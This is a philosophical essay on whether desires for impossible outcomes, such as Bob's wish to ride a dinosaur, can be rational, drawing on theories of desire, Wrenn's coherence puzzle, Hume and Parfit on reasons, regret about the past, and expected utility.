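# Wanting what cannot be had: whether unrealisable desires are rational, and what reward has to do with it

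## What it is to desire something that cannot happen

An unrealisable desire is a desire for an outcome that cannot come about. People commonly want to have spoken differently to a parent who has since died, to live for ever, or to be nineteen again, and most of them know that it will not happen. Philosophers since antiquity have discussed these desires, usually while writing about something else, such as choice or regret, and they still disagree about whether there is anything wrong with having them. They disagree partly because the word "desire" covers several states of mind, including a readiness to act, a feeling and a judgement of worth. These usually occur together, but when the outcome is impossible a person can have some without the others, and it is then unclear which of them is the desire.

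A thought experiment from a 2013 online discussion illustrates the problem. A man called Bob wants, for its own sake, to travel back in time and ride a dinosaur. He studies physics to learn how to build a time machine, but the more he learns, the clearer it becomes that no one will ever build one. (In the original version, Bob discovers that his desire makes no sense at all, which is different from discovering that it is impossible to fulfil.) There are ways to give Bob the experience of riding a dinosaur, but he turns them down because he wants both the experience and the knowledge that it corresponds to something that really happened.

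Is Bob irrational if he still wants the ride? Would the imitation be enough if he could not tell it from the real thing? And should he want something else, given that he has only one life and can never visit the Cretaceous?

A common picture of belief and desire suggests that there is nothing wrong with Bob. As *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) describes it, a belief that fails to match the world ought to change, whereas when a desire is unfulfilled, the world ought to change, and it would be a mistake to drop the desire merely because it is frustrated. On this picture, the physics gives Bob reason to change his beliefs but not his desire. This fits thirst and ambition well enough, but it is much less clear what it means to say that the world ought to change when nothing could change it.

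### Kinds of impossible outcome

Outcomes are impossible in different ways, and some of the differences bear on what a person could sensibly do or feel about them.

Some are contradictory. Pi cannot be a rational number, that is, a ratio of two whole numbers. Johann Lambert proved as much in the 1760s, and no different history or different physics would have made it one. Other outcomes involve no contradiction and still conflict with the laws of nature, as a perpetual motion machine does. Bob's ride belongs here, or at least the story treats it so. (Physicists have not entirely closed the question of whether general relativity permits travel into the past. For the example it is enough that Bob has good grounds to rule it out.)

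Some of these desires are about the past. A woman who turned down a job in Lisbon and now wants to have taken it wants something that was once easy, since she only had to sign, and that is impossible now only because that time has passed. A man of sixty who wants to dance the lead in *Swan Lake* at the Bolshoi wants something that other people do every season, but a fact about him, his age, makes it impossible.

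People can also be wrong about what is impossible. Suppose a woman longs to hear her brother's voice again and believes he drowned, when he is alive in another country. Her desire could come true, but it feels the same to her as it would to someone whose brother did drown, and if one of them is unreasonable, it is hard to see how the other isn't. People also make the reverse mistake. For some two thousand years, geometers tried to use a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, until Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. Their desire wasn't irrational, since nobody yet knew that it couldn't be fulfilled.

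Whether a desire is irrational depends on what the person believes, or has good reason to believe, about the outcome, rather than on whether the outcome is actually possible. Belief comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and measure from 0 to 1. Few people who call something impossible have a credence in it of exactly 0. Bob's credence in time travel may be one in ten million. If he wants the ride and spends an afternoon on it, he is acting on a very small chance. That may be foolish, but it is a more familiar kind of foolishness than wanting something one is certain cannot happen.

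### Ends, means and satisfaction

Bob wants the ride for its own sake, so his desire is terminal, or "intrinsic", as many philosophers call it. His desire to master physics was instrumental, because he wanted that as a means. A single desire can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep.

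Bad news about the world affects the two kinds of desire differently. An instrumental desire rests on a belief that the means will lead to the end, and it loses its point without that belief. Bob therefore no longer has a reason to study physics if he never cared about it for its own sake. His desire to ride a dinosaur did not rest on such a belief, and nothing he learned from physics showed that the ride was less worth wanting than he had supposed.

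Bob may, however, have misdescribed what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "realizer desire" for wanting something because it would be an instance of what one wants for its own sake. For example, someone who wants to be civil may want not to yell at a drunk under her window, because keeping quiet is a way of being civil rather than a means to it. Perhaps Bob fundamentally wants to be close to very large animals. If so, physics rules out the dinosaur, but he can still get what he wants by being close to elephants. This is surely true of some desires that look unrealisable, though it would be too quick to say it is true of many. The hard case is the one in which Bob would accept only the dinosaur.

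"Irrational" has two senses that are easy to run together. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own attitudes, whatever they are about. Someone who intends to catch the six o'clock train, believes that she must leave now to catch it, and has no intention of leaving now is structurally irrational, and one can see this without knowing whether the journey is worth making. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, such as the worth of the thing one wants. A man who would give up his sight for a complete set of old bus timetables may be perfectly coherent; the complaint against him is that the timetables are not worth it. Critics could bring either charge against Bob. One might hold that wanting the ride clashes with believing that there can be no ride. Another might find no clash and still say that there is little reason to care about something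 that will never come. (A critic who says only that dinosaur rides are childish has no quarrel with impossibility. He would say the same if time machines were on sale.)

The imitation ride calls for a different distinction, between satisfaction and felt satisfaction. A desire is satisfied when the desired outcome is the case, whether or not anyone knows it. Felt satisfaction is the pleasure or relief of seeming to have got what one wanted. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, the philosopher Declan Smithies points out that each can occur without the other. A person whose desire has come true may feel nothing because she has not heard, and a person who wrongly believes that hers has come true may be delighted. Even someone who correctly believes that her desire has come true may feel no pleasure. Smithies imagines a woman called Barbara who wants to keep watching a game in a bar and asks the bartender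 to leave it on, though depression has made her too numb to enjoy it.

An imitation that fooled Bob would give him felt satisfaction, but his desire would be no closer to being satisfied. Many people who say they want to do something would be content with the experience of doing it, even if they knew it was only the experience, but Bob would not. Reward differs from both kinds of satisfaction. It is the signal in a brain or a learning program that strengthens or weakens what led to it, and it need not be felt. For example, a program that learns backgammon may receive a reward for each win, but we need not suppose that it enjoys winning.

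Satisfaction also matters to how desires end. Philosophers since Plato have commonly held that one cannot desire what one already has. In Lauria and Deonna's example, the desire to climb Mount Etna ends once one has climbed it. Some philosophers dispute this principle. If it holds, Bob's desire cannot end in the ordinary way, by being satisfied, so it must fade, change or last for the rest of his life.

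### Wish and choice

Some philosophers would deny that Bob has such a desire at all, on the ground that nobody really desires what he takes to be impossible. The classic discussion is in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.2), where Aristotle distinguishes choice from wish. He argues that no one chooses impossible things, and that a person who claimed to would seem a fool, but that one can wish for them, for example for immortality. One can also wish for possible things that one's own efforts could never bring about, such as victory for a particular actor or athlete. He adds that wish has more to do with the end and choice with the means. For example, we wish to be healthy, and we choose the things that will make us healthy.

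In these terms, Bob can wish for the ride but cannot choose it. That seems right, and it partly explains the feeling that something is amiss with him. If he accepted that no time machine can work and still tried to build one, he would be making a serious mistake, but the mistake would lie in building it, not in wishing for the ride. A goal, meaning an outcome that one sets out to bring about, has to meet a condition that a wish does not.

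Aristotle's account of wish is compatible with Bob desiring the ride. Aristotle counts wish as one kind of desire, alongside appetite and spirit, and in this chapter he contrasts it with choice. The best support for the idea that a wish falls short of a desire comes from the theory that desire is a readiness to act.

### Desire as readiness to act

Lauria and Deonna write that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desire is essentially a motivational state, and they call this assumption the main dogma of the subject. A person can crave a mango without being willing to go to the shop, so action theorists define desire as a disposition to act, which doesn't require actually trying. In the simplest version, an organism desires p (where p is some state of affairs) if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p. This definition is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed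 to act so as to stutter but has no desire to. The more usual version adds belief, so that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p.

Even this may count too many states as desires. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees, though he has no interest in hearing anything. Smithies takes the example to show that motivation is not enough for desire, because the man has no reason to turn the radios on and any real desire would have given him one. Several philosophers reject the argument's premise that all terminal desires supply reasons, but it is still odd to say that the man wants the radios on.

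Bob's case raises the opposite worry, that the action theory leaves out too much. He believes that no action is likely to get him to the Cretaceous, so there is nothing for him to do. But a disposition can exist without ever being exercised, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. If Bob came to believe that a machine in Nevada could send him back, he would take the next flight there, and his years of physics are good evidence of this. By that test he desires the ride, so his case poses no special problem for the action theory.

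The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes three harder cases from Timothy Schroeder, who holds that desires are mechanisms of reward-based learning. A student wants pi to be a rational number, a man wants never to have been born, and an applicant wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. These look like desires, but they do not seem to consist in facts about what the person does, or even about what the person would do if foolish enough to think that action could help.

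The cases are hard for different reasons. With pi, the disposition would be triggered by a belief that some action is likely to make pi rational, and it is difficult to say what holding that belief would involve. Perhaps the student could believe that God answers prayers about arithmetic. Descartes held that God could have made the truths of mathematics otherwise, so a serious person could entertain the thought. The man's never having been born is at least a coherent state of affairs, since the world could have gone on without him, but he would have to have been born to do anything to bring it about.

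The committee case is the oddest, because what the applicant wants may well happen. She wants the committee to decide for her whatever she does, and committees do make up their minds in advance. But on a strict reading of her desire, she cannot coherently believe that an act of hers would bring this about. If she secured the decision by bribing the chair, the committee might have decided the other way without the bribe, so the decision would not be independent of what she did. A bribe today would serve if the desire were loosened to "whatever I do from tomorrow on", but she may not want it loosened. So impossibility is not really what makes trouble for the action theory. The applicant's desire is a harder case for the theory than Bob's desire for an impossible ride, even though hers could be satisfied.

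Action theorists can reply that these attitudes are wishes, or something else related to desire, rather than true desires. Or they can reply, as David Wall does, that people with these desires are still disposed to act on them, but that moderately reasonable people are unlikely to do so.

Wall's reply works fairly well for pi. If the student were shown a button that she believed would make pi rational, and did not bother to press it, one might doubt that she wanted pi to be rational. The reply works less well for the committee on the strict reading, where it is hard to say what someone would be disposed to do. And if the disposition never shows itself in a sane person, we need evidence other than action that it exists. In practice, people go by whether the person sighs over the thing, daydreams about it and speaks of its absence as a pity. On rival theories, those signs are much closer to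 the desire itself.

Ordinary speech supports the appeal to wishes, since English speakers say "I wish I had never been born" far more readily than "I desire" it. But if believing that something is impossible makes an attitude a wish, then Bob's desire became a wish on the day he finished the textbook, and it would become a desire again if a crank convinced him that the textbook was wrong. Throughout, he would have daydreamed about the same ride with the same pang. It seems simpler to say that one attitude persisted while his beliefs changed. An action theorist can answer that when we ask what Bob desires, we want to know whether he is about to do anything. That is fair if the aim is to predict his behaviour, but less convincing as an account of what he cares about.

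### Desire as pleasure

On a simple pleasure-based theory, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. Galen Strawson, one of the theory's few recent sympathisers, supports the link between desire and feeling by imagining creatures called the Weather Watchers. They are intelligent and sentient, rooted to the surface of their planet, and profoundly interested in the local weather. They cannot behave in any way and are not even disposed to. Yet if sunshine delights them and rain dismays them, it is natural to say that they want sun.

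Strawson describes the creatures as having desires, but an action theorist may reject that description. The theorist must then maintain that creatures who are pleased by the sun and upset by the rain do not mind, in the sense relevant to wanting, which way the weather turns. That is hard to defend, though not contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there may be real people in a similar position, whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act but left their feelings. The story does not itself concern anything impossible, since the sun may come out at any moment. It bears on Bob because, if a creature with no way to act on its desires can still have them, having no way to act cannot be what disqualifies Bob from desiring.

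Most of Schroeder's cases fit the theory. A student who is fooled by a false proof that pi is rational may be briefly happy. The applicant will be relieved to hear that the committee had made up its mind from the start. Only the man who wants never to have been born is a harder case, because it can hardly seem to him that he was not born. The displeasure half of the theory still applies to him, since it seems to him that he was born and this displeases him.

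Smithies proposes a change that helps here, though he makes it for a different reason. He imagines Charlotte, who wants to see a rare sport again only while she is unsure whether she will get the chance. If she learns that she will, or that she never will, she loses interest. So she has a desire but is not disposed to be pleased on learning that it will come true. Smithies therefore replaces believing with imagining. On his account, to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines that p, or displeasure in what one imagines when one imagines that not-p. Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* enjoys the thought of Demetrius loving her and suffers because he does not. Bob is in much the same state about the dinosaur. The man can imagine a world without him in it. But it is doubtful whether the student can imagine pi being rational, as opposed to imagining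 the headlines, and the revised theory may handle this case less well than the original.

Tying desire to imagination also risks counting too many things as desires. Someone might enjoy the fantasy of leaving work and family to live alone in the woods without, it seems, wanting to do it. Smithies answers that such a person does have some desire to live in the woods, but a stronger desire to stay outweighs it. This answer is harder to check when the outcome is impossible. The person never gets to choose, so nothing they do distinguishes a real longing to ride a dinosaur from a pleasant daydream about being a dragon. Displeasure is probably a better test, since Bob minds that he will never ride a dinosaur, while the daydreamer isn't bothered that he will never be a dragon.

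### Desire as seeing something as good

The remaining view ties desire to value. In its simplest form, to desire p is to believe that p is good. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie say instead that p *appears* good to the person who desires it, since someone can believe that a thing is good without finding it appealing. Lauria and Deonna trace the general conception back at least to Aristotle. It fits with his claim that people can wish for immortality, since a person can see something as good without seeing any way to get it.

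All of Schroeder's cases count as desires if to desire something is to believe it good. The chorus in Sophocles' *Oedipus at Colonus* declares that never to have been born is best. The applicant thinks a safe decision would be good, and a student who has had to memorise digits may think it would be much better if pi were rational. If anything, this view counts too much as desire. A person may sincerely believe that it would have been good for the library at Alexandria to survive, yet not want it in any way that she or anyone else would notice. The appearance version handles her case better, because the thought of the library surviving may not appeal to her.

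The view that desiring something involves representing it as good also faces difficulties unrelated to impossibility. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that rats represent anything as good. David Lewis also argued that the version of the view that treats desires as beliefs leads to inconsistencies within a familiar form of decision theory, because rational people revise beliefs and desires by different rules. Defenders have answered with other formulations of the thesis, and Stampe and Oddie avoid the argument because they do not treat desires as beliefs.

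### What depends on the word

None of these theories is generally accepted, and some philosophers instead count a state as a desire if it has enough of the usual features, including action, pleasure, apparent goodness and attention that keeps returning to the thing. Bob's state has nearly all of these and lacks only an action he could take, so it seems reasonable to call it a desire. On this view the student's attitude to pi is close to a borderline case, which may be right.

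Saying that Bob merely wishes for the ride does little to settle whether his attitude is rational. An action theorist who says this can dismiss the question of whether it is irrational to desire the impossible, on the grounds that nobody knowingly does so. But we can ask the same question about *wishing* for the ride. Bob still ranks a world in which he rides the dinosaur above one in which he does not, the imitation still fails to give him what he was after, and his time in the garage still needs a defence.

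Whether Bob's attitude counts as a desire or a wish matters more when someone makes a claim about all desires. Smithies holds that every terminal desire gives a person some reason to do whatever she has reason to believe will satisfy it. He applies this even to the Weather Watchers, who would have a reason to try prayer if they had reason to think that it worked. If Bob's attitude is a desire, the same holds for him, though he will never get the chance to act on it. If it is only a wish, Smithies's claim does not cover it, and someone would have to argue separately that wishes give reasons. The same goes for charges of incoherence. A rule against intending what one believes impossible does not by itself apply to Bob, because he intends nothing. A critic who wants to extend the rule to him must show that wanting resembles intending in the relevant way. Using "desire" broadly, for any state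 of favouring an outcome whether or not one acts on it, leaves that question open, while the narrow use would settle it by definition.

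## Whether it is incoherent to want what one believes impossible

Bob wants to ride a dinosaur but does not intend to, so a rule against intending the impossible does not apply to him. In *A Puzzle about Desire*, however, Chase Wrenn derives from four principles that look harmless the conclusion that an ideally rational person never wants what she believes to be false. This conclusion does apply to Bob, who believes that he will never ride a dinosaur. Wrenn finds it unacceptable and treats the argument as a puzzle about where the reasoning fails, but a critic of unrealisable desires could try accepting the conclusion.

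### An argument that such desires are irrational

The principles concern only what Wrenn calls full desire, which is wanting something wholeheartedly after considering everything relevant. A passing urge or a slight preference does not count. The four principles describe an ideally rational person:

- *Awareness.* If she believes P, she knows that she believes P.
- *Epistemic responsibility.* For any P that she considers, she wants it to be the case that she believes P only if P is true.
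- *Conative consequence.* If she wants it to be the case that if P then Q, and she knows P, then she wants Q. ("Conative" means having to do with desire.)
- *Consistency.* She does not want P and also want not-P.

Wrenn's example is Sarah, a perfectly rational Yankees fan whose team is behind. The argument runs as follows.

1. Sarah believes that the Yankees are losing.
2. She wants them not to be losing.
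3. By epistemic responsibility, she wants it to be the case that if she believes they are losing, they are losing.
4. By awareness, she knows that she believes they are losing.
5. By conative consequence, from 3 and 4, she wants them to be losing.
6. By consistency, she cannot want them both to be losing and not to be losing.

So if Sarah is perfectly rational, she does not both believe that her team is losing and want it not to be. Wrenn says we can't know how she manages this. She might be a Stoic, who adjusts her desires to fit her beliefs, or a wishful thinker, who adjusts her beliefs to fit her desires. By the same reasoning, since Bob believes he will never ride a dinosaur, he wants never to ride one.

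The argument does not depend on the desire being impossible to satisfy, so it gives the critic no special complaint against Bob. If it is sound, it is equally irrational for a patient in pain to want not to be in pain, and Bob is no less rational than any fan of a losing team. Anyone who thinks the fan is rational must reject one of the argument's principles, and can then no longer use the argument to show that Bob is irrational.

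### Which principle fails

Awareness is false of real people, who have beliefs they don't notice. But the argument still works if we restrict it to beliefs people know they have, and Bob knows what he believes about time travel. Consistency seems right about what people want wholeheartedly, after weighing everything. It seems irrational to want in this way both to take a job abroad and to stay near one's parents. People often do want both, which looks like a counterexample, but those desires are partial.

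Wrenn reports that people often blame the principle of epistemic responsibility. One objection is that a person can want to have only true beliefs, and believe that there is injustice, without wanting there to be injustice. He answers that the principle implies that she wants injustice only when combined with awareness and conative consequence, so we would need an independent reason to blame epistemic responsibility rather than one of the others. He adds that she does have some reason to want there to be injustice, because if there were none, her belief would be false. Christian Piller, who published a version of the same argument in 2009, thinks it absurd that believing something bad will happen should be a reason to want it. Wrenn replies with the example of a mild headache that you expect next Wednesday. Either you will have the headache or your belief is false, and both are bad. This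 does seem to give you a reason to want the headache, but the reason is so slight that it could hardly support a wholehearted desire for one.

Another objection is that people have a single general desire to believe only truths, rather than a separate desire about each proposition. Wrenn doubts that someone can have the general desire wholeheartedly without the particular ones. For example, a teacher who says he wants all his students to do well, but doesn't want Mr Ornery to do well because he despises him, does not fully want all his students to do well.

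A person might also be better off having some beliefs whether or not they are true. Wrenn cites Ernest Sosa's example, the belief that his dead parents loved him. Wrenn answers that such cases are exceptional. To block the argument, someone would have to want, all things considered, to believe P while P is false, which he calls a very odd desire.

Wanting to be wrong isn't always odd. A man who finds a lump and believes it is malignant hopes he is wrong. He would most like to be healthy and know it. But since he already believes the lump is malignant, he is either right and ill or wrong and healthy, and he would much rather be wrong. Sarah, too, would rather be wrong about the score.

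F. C. T. Moore objected to the remaining principle, conative consequence, because a belief and a conditional desire can move someone to act without any further desire. Wrenn replies that this concerns what causes action, whereas the principle concerns what a person's attitudes commit her to. He also considers an apparent counterexample. Suppose I want you to file for bankruptcy only if you cannot pay your bills, and I learn that you have filed. The principle seems to require me to want you to be unable to pay. Wrenn answers that I can give up the conditional desire instead, since the principle rules out only a combination of attitudes. If I am unwilling to want you to be unable to pay, that is evidence that I never fully wanted the conditional, and I may just have wanted you not to file at all.

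These replies are much less convincing in other cases. Suppose a woman wants her smoke alarm to sound only if there is a fire, and one night it sounds. By conative consequence, she must either want her house to be on fire or stop wanting the alarm to sound only if there is a fire. But she has no reason to do either. She wants the alarm to match the facts, so if there is no fire, she wants it to be silent. Similarly, someone who wants her beliefs to be true wants them to match the facts, and finding out what she believes gives her no reason to want the facts to be that way.

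Wrenn could say that once the alarm is sounding, the woman would much prefer a false alarm, so she no longer wants it, all things considered, to sound only if there is a fire. That is true in one sense, but in the same sense Sarah does not want her belief about the score to be true, and epistemic responsibility fails. The argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in what it is to want only true beliefs. Epistemic responsibility is plausible only if this is a standing demand on one's beliefs, and conative consequence only if it is a preference among the possibilities that remain, given what one already believes. The first reading is more natural, so conative consequence is probably the weakest of the four principles.

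According to a common picture, desires, unlike beliefs, need not fit the world. This helps to explain why the conclusion is unacceptable, but Wrenn points out that none of the four principles conflicts with the picture, so it does not identify the step that leads to the conclusion. He also rejects the suggestion that the principles hold only in normal circumstances, because wanting something to be true while believing it false is perfectly normal.

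### Desire as a preference between possibilities

Wrenn's own solution is what he calls the contrastive conception of desire, on which to desire P is to prefer the way things would be if P were true to the way they would be if P were false. Someone can be certain that he is being tortured and still want not to be, because he thinks things would be better if he were not.

Which possibilities count depends on the context. In Wrenn's example, Bill has looked at the dessert menu and wants the Black Forest torte. Then Amanda mentions the excellent cheesecake at the restaurant next door, and Bill may no longer want the torte. His tastes haven't changed, but he is now comparing the torte with the cheesecake.

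This explains what goes wrong in Sarah's case. When she wants the Yankees not to be losing, she compares situations in which the score differs. When she wants to believe only truths, she holds the score fixed, compares situations in which her beliefs differ, and prefers those in which she is not mistaken. Wrenn therefore revises the principles. Consistency now forbids wanting P and not-P only relative to the same set of possibilities. Conative consequence now applies only where the falsity of P is not among the possibilities under comparison. Wrenn's example of why this restriction is needed is that I may want you to commit any murders gently, and know that you are committing some, but still want you to commit none. With these changes, the argument's conclusion no longer follows.

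Piller solves the problem by giving up the desire to believe only truths. On his account, a rational person wants to believe a proposition that interests her if it is true, and wants not to believe two propositions that contradict each other. Wrenn's objection to this seems fair. He argues that it makes false belief bad only because it involves ignorance or contradiction, when being wrong is often worse than having no opinion, as a losing bet is worse than no bet.

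Wrenn does not claim to have proved the contrastive view, and he knows of no direct argument for it. He also leaves open whether the relevant possibilities are those that matter to the person with the desire or to the person describing it. He shows that a version of the puzzle arises in decision theory, where desire comes in degrees, and applies the same remedy there. But the smoke alarm example is enough to cast doubt on conative consequence, so one can reject the original argument without adopting his theory.

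If the contrastive view is correct, Bob's desire is coherent, because he prefers the way things would be if he rode a dinosaur to the way they would be if he didn't. It is less clear what his preferred situation includes. Wrenn notes that a taxidermist who imagines kangaroos without tails pictures the usual animal with a piece missing, whereas a biologist has to imagine a different evolutionary history and perhaps an animal more like a koala. Bob probably pictures the world as it is with one working machine added, not a universe with different laws. For the student who wants pi to be rational, it is doubtful that there is any way things would be if it were.

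### Requirements of coherence

Even if Wrenn's argument fails, Bob might violate some other rule of coherence. Philosophers who study structural rationality have mostly discussed beliefs and intentions, but some of their rules have plausible counterparts for desires.

One requirement of rationality, the means-end requirement, is that if you want E for its own sake and believe that M is a means to E, then you want M. It needs a restriction, or we would have to want every outlandish means to everything we want. A sensible restriction is that the requirement applies only when you have noticed that M is a means to something you want. The desire for M may be very weak, and you can also comply by giving up the desire for E.

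Bob easily meets this requirement. He believes that nothing he could do is a means to the ride, but that a working time machine would be. He should therefore want there to be one, and no doubt he does. Coherence here requires him to have a second impossible desire rather than give up the first.

Standards of coherence of this kind apply even to desires that cannot affect what someone does. Suppose a woman on a delayed flight wants above all to reach her sister's wedding, and knows that only a strong tailwind will get her there in time. If she had no desire at all for a tailwind, something would be wrong with her thinking, although she can do nothing about the wind. Or suppose Bob would rather ride a stegosaurus than a triceratops, a triceratops than a diplodocus, and a diplodocus than a stegosaurus. His preferences are incoherent because they run in a circle, and it is irrelevant that he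 can never ride any of these animals.

Rationality also requires you to intend to do what you most want to do, if you believe you can do it, though you may reasonably form the intention later. Bob may want the ride more than anything else, but he does not believe he can have it, so he need not intend to take it. Without the condition about belief, the rule would require people to intend what they believe impossible. The obvious way to avoid that absurdity is to limit the rule rather than forbid the desire.

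A stronger case against Bob comes from the theory that desires are beliefs. In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Alex Gregory argues that to desire something is to believe you have a reason to bring it about. On this theory, Bob believes he has a reason to bring about a ride that he also believes he cannot bring about. If nobody can have a reason to do what they are unable to do, then Bob's desire is a mistaken belief. If Bob also accepts that principle, his beliefs are inconsistent.

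That would be a real incoherence, and one specifically about impossibility, but it depends on both the theory itself and the claim that reasons require ability, and both are disputed. Some cases count against the claim about ability. If I have promised to meet you at noon and a landslide closes the only road, I still seem to have a reason to be there, which is why I owe you a call. One could also keep the claim about ability and conclude that the theory applies only to desires about what one might do. Bob could then have a reason to favour the ride without having a reason to bring it about.

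### Desires that no action could serve

In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) calls a desire "rationally impotent" if it fails to make actions rational even when they would satisfy it, or when the person believes that they would. He argues that no desire for something for its own sake can be rationally impotent, but he excludes desires for logically impossible things from the discussion.

He distinguishes two ways to assess an action. The first uses the person's own desires and beliefs. By this standard, a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem, and does not know that it is unprovable, has a reason to try. The second keeps her desires but corrects her beliefs, as we do when we give advice. If a friend wants to make money and thinks Megamotors is a good investment, but I know the stock is about to crash, I should not tell her to buy it. By this second standard, the mathematician's desire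 gives her no reason to do anything, because nothing she does could produce a proof.

Hubin also leaves these desires out because the dispute about irrational desires is about other cases. Philosophers who doubt that every desire supplies reasons have in mind people like Hume's character, who would rather the whole world were destroyed than have his finger scratched.

Hubin does not exclude Bob's ride, since it involves no contradiction, but his point about means applies to it just as well. No action is a means to the ride, and Bob already knows this, so on both kinds of assessment there is nothing for him to do. A desire can fail to guide action simply because no action would help satisfy it, and that falls well short of showing that Bob should not have the desire.

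### Whether the object of a desire gives reasons to want it

Even if Bob's attitudes are coherent, he might have no good reason to want the ride. Hume and Derek Parfit disagree about whether a desire can be criticised on that ground.

As Hubin explains Hume's view, desires do not represent anything, so they cannot be true or false, and they cannot in themselves conflict with reason. A desire is irrational only when it rests on an irrational belief, as when someone wants to wear a garlic necklace because he irrationally believes in vampires. Bob's desire for the ride rests on no such belief, so Hume would not consider it irrational.

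Hubin thinks Hume's argument is bad because it implies that an action can be irrational only because of an irrational belief. A gambler who knows that each spin of the wheel is independent of the last, and who cares only about winning, plainly acts irrationally by betting as though the spins were connected. Hubin still accepts something close to Hume's conclusion, which is that we can criticise a terminal desire for interfering with a person's other desires, but not for its object.

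Other philosophers reject Hume's premise that there is nothing for desires to get right. Gregory (2026), in his review of Allan Hazlett's *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, describes Hazlett's view that desires have accuracy conditions, so a desire can be accurate or inaccurate somewhat as a belief can. If so, Hume cannot use that premise to exempt desires from criticism. Bob's desire could still be accurate, though. If the accuracy of a desire depends on the worth of its object, an impossible ride can be as worth wanting as a possible one. If it instead depended on whether the object exists or will exist, every frustrated desire would be inaccurate, and we would be back at Wrenn's conclusion.

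Parfit argues in *Rationality and Reasons* that facts about what we want can give us reasons to want it. He calls these reasons object-given and distinguishes them from state-given reasons, which come from facts about having the desire. If you are suffering, I have an object-given reason to want your suffering to end, because of what it is like. I may also have a state-given reason, because my sympathy would comfort you. He holds that theories on which all reasons come from our desires cannot explain the most important object-given reasons. On such theories, my reason to want your suffering to end for its own sake would have to be that I want it to end, but a desire cannot be a reason for having that same desire.

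Elsewhere Parfit claims that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring. Hubin calls this a bald assertion. He accepts that things can be desirable morally, aesthetically or in other ways, but says each of these relies on a standard independent of what any particular person wants. He argues that Parfit would have to show that reason itself demands one of these standards, because it is easy to devise a standard that endorses any consistent set of desires.

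This dispute makes little difference to Bob's case. On Hume's and Hubin's views, he needs no reason to want the ride. On Parfit's, he needs one, but it would come from what the ride would be like, which learning physics has not changed. He has lost any reason that depended on the ride's effects, because it will have none. If the desire is making him miserable, he might have state-given reasons to be rid of it, but those concern the desire and not the ride. A critic might object that Parfit often speaks of what is "worth achieving", and that nothing unachievable is worth achieving. But Parfit also speaks of what would be good in itself, and something can meet that description without being achievable.

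### Wanting the past to have been different

Few people think it irrational to wish that the Holocaust had not happened. Kahane, in *History and Persons*, observes that this wish cannot come true, because no one can change the past. We can no longer prevent past suffering, but he thinks it still matters as something to know and care about. Wallace, in *Replies*, similarly holds that anyone with a stake in the things that matter cannot avoid some tendency to react emotionally to the past.

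Hume and Parfit can both allow the wish that the Holocaust had never happened. It rests on no false belief, and the victims' suffering, no less terrible for being past, seems to be the kind of fact that Parfit thinks gives us reasons. The two disagree about someone who knows what happened and does not mind. Hume would say that such a person may be callous but is not contrary to reason, but Parfit would say that he fails to respond to reasons he has. Neither view supports calling the wish irrational because nothing can now fulfil it. If a critic of Bob relies on a general principle that we have no reason to want what cannot happen, the principle also implies that we have no reason to wish the Holocaust had never happened, and that is a good reason to reject the principle.

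Coherence still places some limits on these wishes. Most of us are glad that we and the people we love exist. But Kahane, following Robert Adams and Saul Smilansky, points out that a major historical event changes who meets whom and when they conceive children. If the Holocaust had not happened, he would almost certainly never have been born. He argues that we cannot, all things considered, want it not to have happened and also want to have been born. His claim resembles Wrenn's principle of consistency, and both are plausible because they concern only what someone wants after weighing everything.

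Adams and Smilansky disagree about whether to give up our regret about past horrors or our gladness that we exist. Adams says that regret for the First World War should be mainly for the sake of those who suffered in it. But if we also wish away earlier catastrophes, we wish those people away too, since almost nobody born after 1353 would have existed without the Black Death. Kahane sides with Smilansky and keeps the regret. He thinks it would be monstrous to accept past horrors because our existence depended on them, but that we can have a conditional gladness that, given that they happened, we were born afterwards. This removes the conflict but somewhat weakens the gladness. It also shows how one can criticise a set of wishes about the past without calling each of them irrational just because the past is over.

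Kahane does accept that regret, sadness and gladness are subject to a "constraint of realism", which counts against Bob. It makes sense to regret that Hitler survived the attempts on his life, because one of them might have succeeded. It would be bizarre to be full of regret that the Allies did not kidnap Hitler and replace him with Charlie Chaplin, who then ended the war. The woman who turned down the job in Lisbon meets this condition, since she could easily have taken it, but Bob does not, because the ride was never a realistic possibility.

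Kahane does allow, however, that we may prefer the Chaplin story to what happened, in the thin sense of judging it a better alternative. He objects only to treating it as a serious object of feeling. So he would presumably let Bob rank the ride above its absence, and criticise him only if he grieved over it. Even that criticism seems too strong as a general rule. Many people are sad that everyone they love will die, although living for ever has never been a realistic possibility, and it would be strange to call their sadness a childish fantasy. If Bob's grief is silly, the reason is more likely that a dinosaur ride is not worth much grief.

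## Impossible outcomes in decision theory

Even Kahane would allow Bob to rank having the dinosaur ride above not having it. Decision theorists start from such rankings, which they call preferences, and work out what a rational person who has them should choose. They have had little reason to consider impossible outcomes, since nobody can choose one. But two of their leading theories treat these outcomes very differently, and one of them leaves undefined how much a person wants something he is certain is false.

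### Ranking more worlds than can exist

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly someone prefers them. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that the option will lead to it. On the standard view, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that for Bob cake is worth 3, soup is worth 2, going without is worth 0 and the dinosaur ride is worth 1,000. He is in a café and sure to get whatever he orders, so ordering cake has an expected utility of 3 and ordering soup has 2. He could also stand in the car park and wait for a time machine. His credence that one will come is 0, so waiting has an expected utility of (0 × 1,000) + (1 × 0) = 0. He orders the cake, and he would still order it if the ride were worth a billion.

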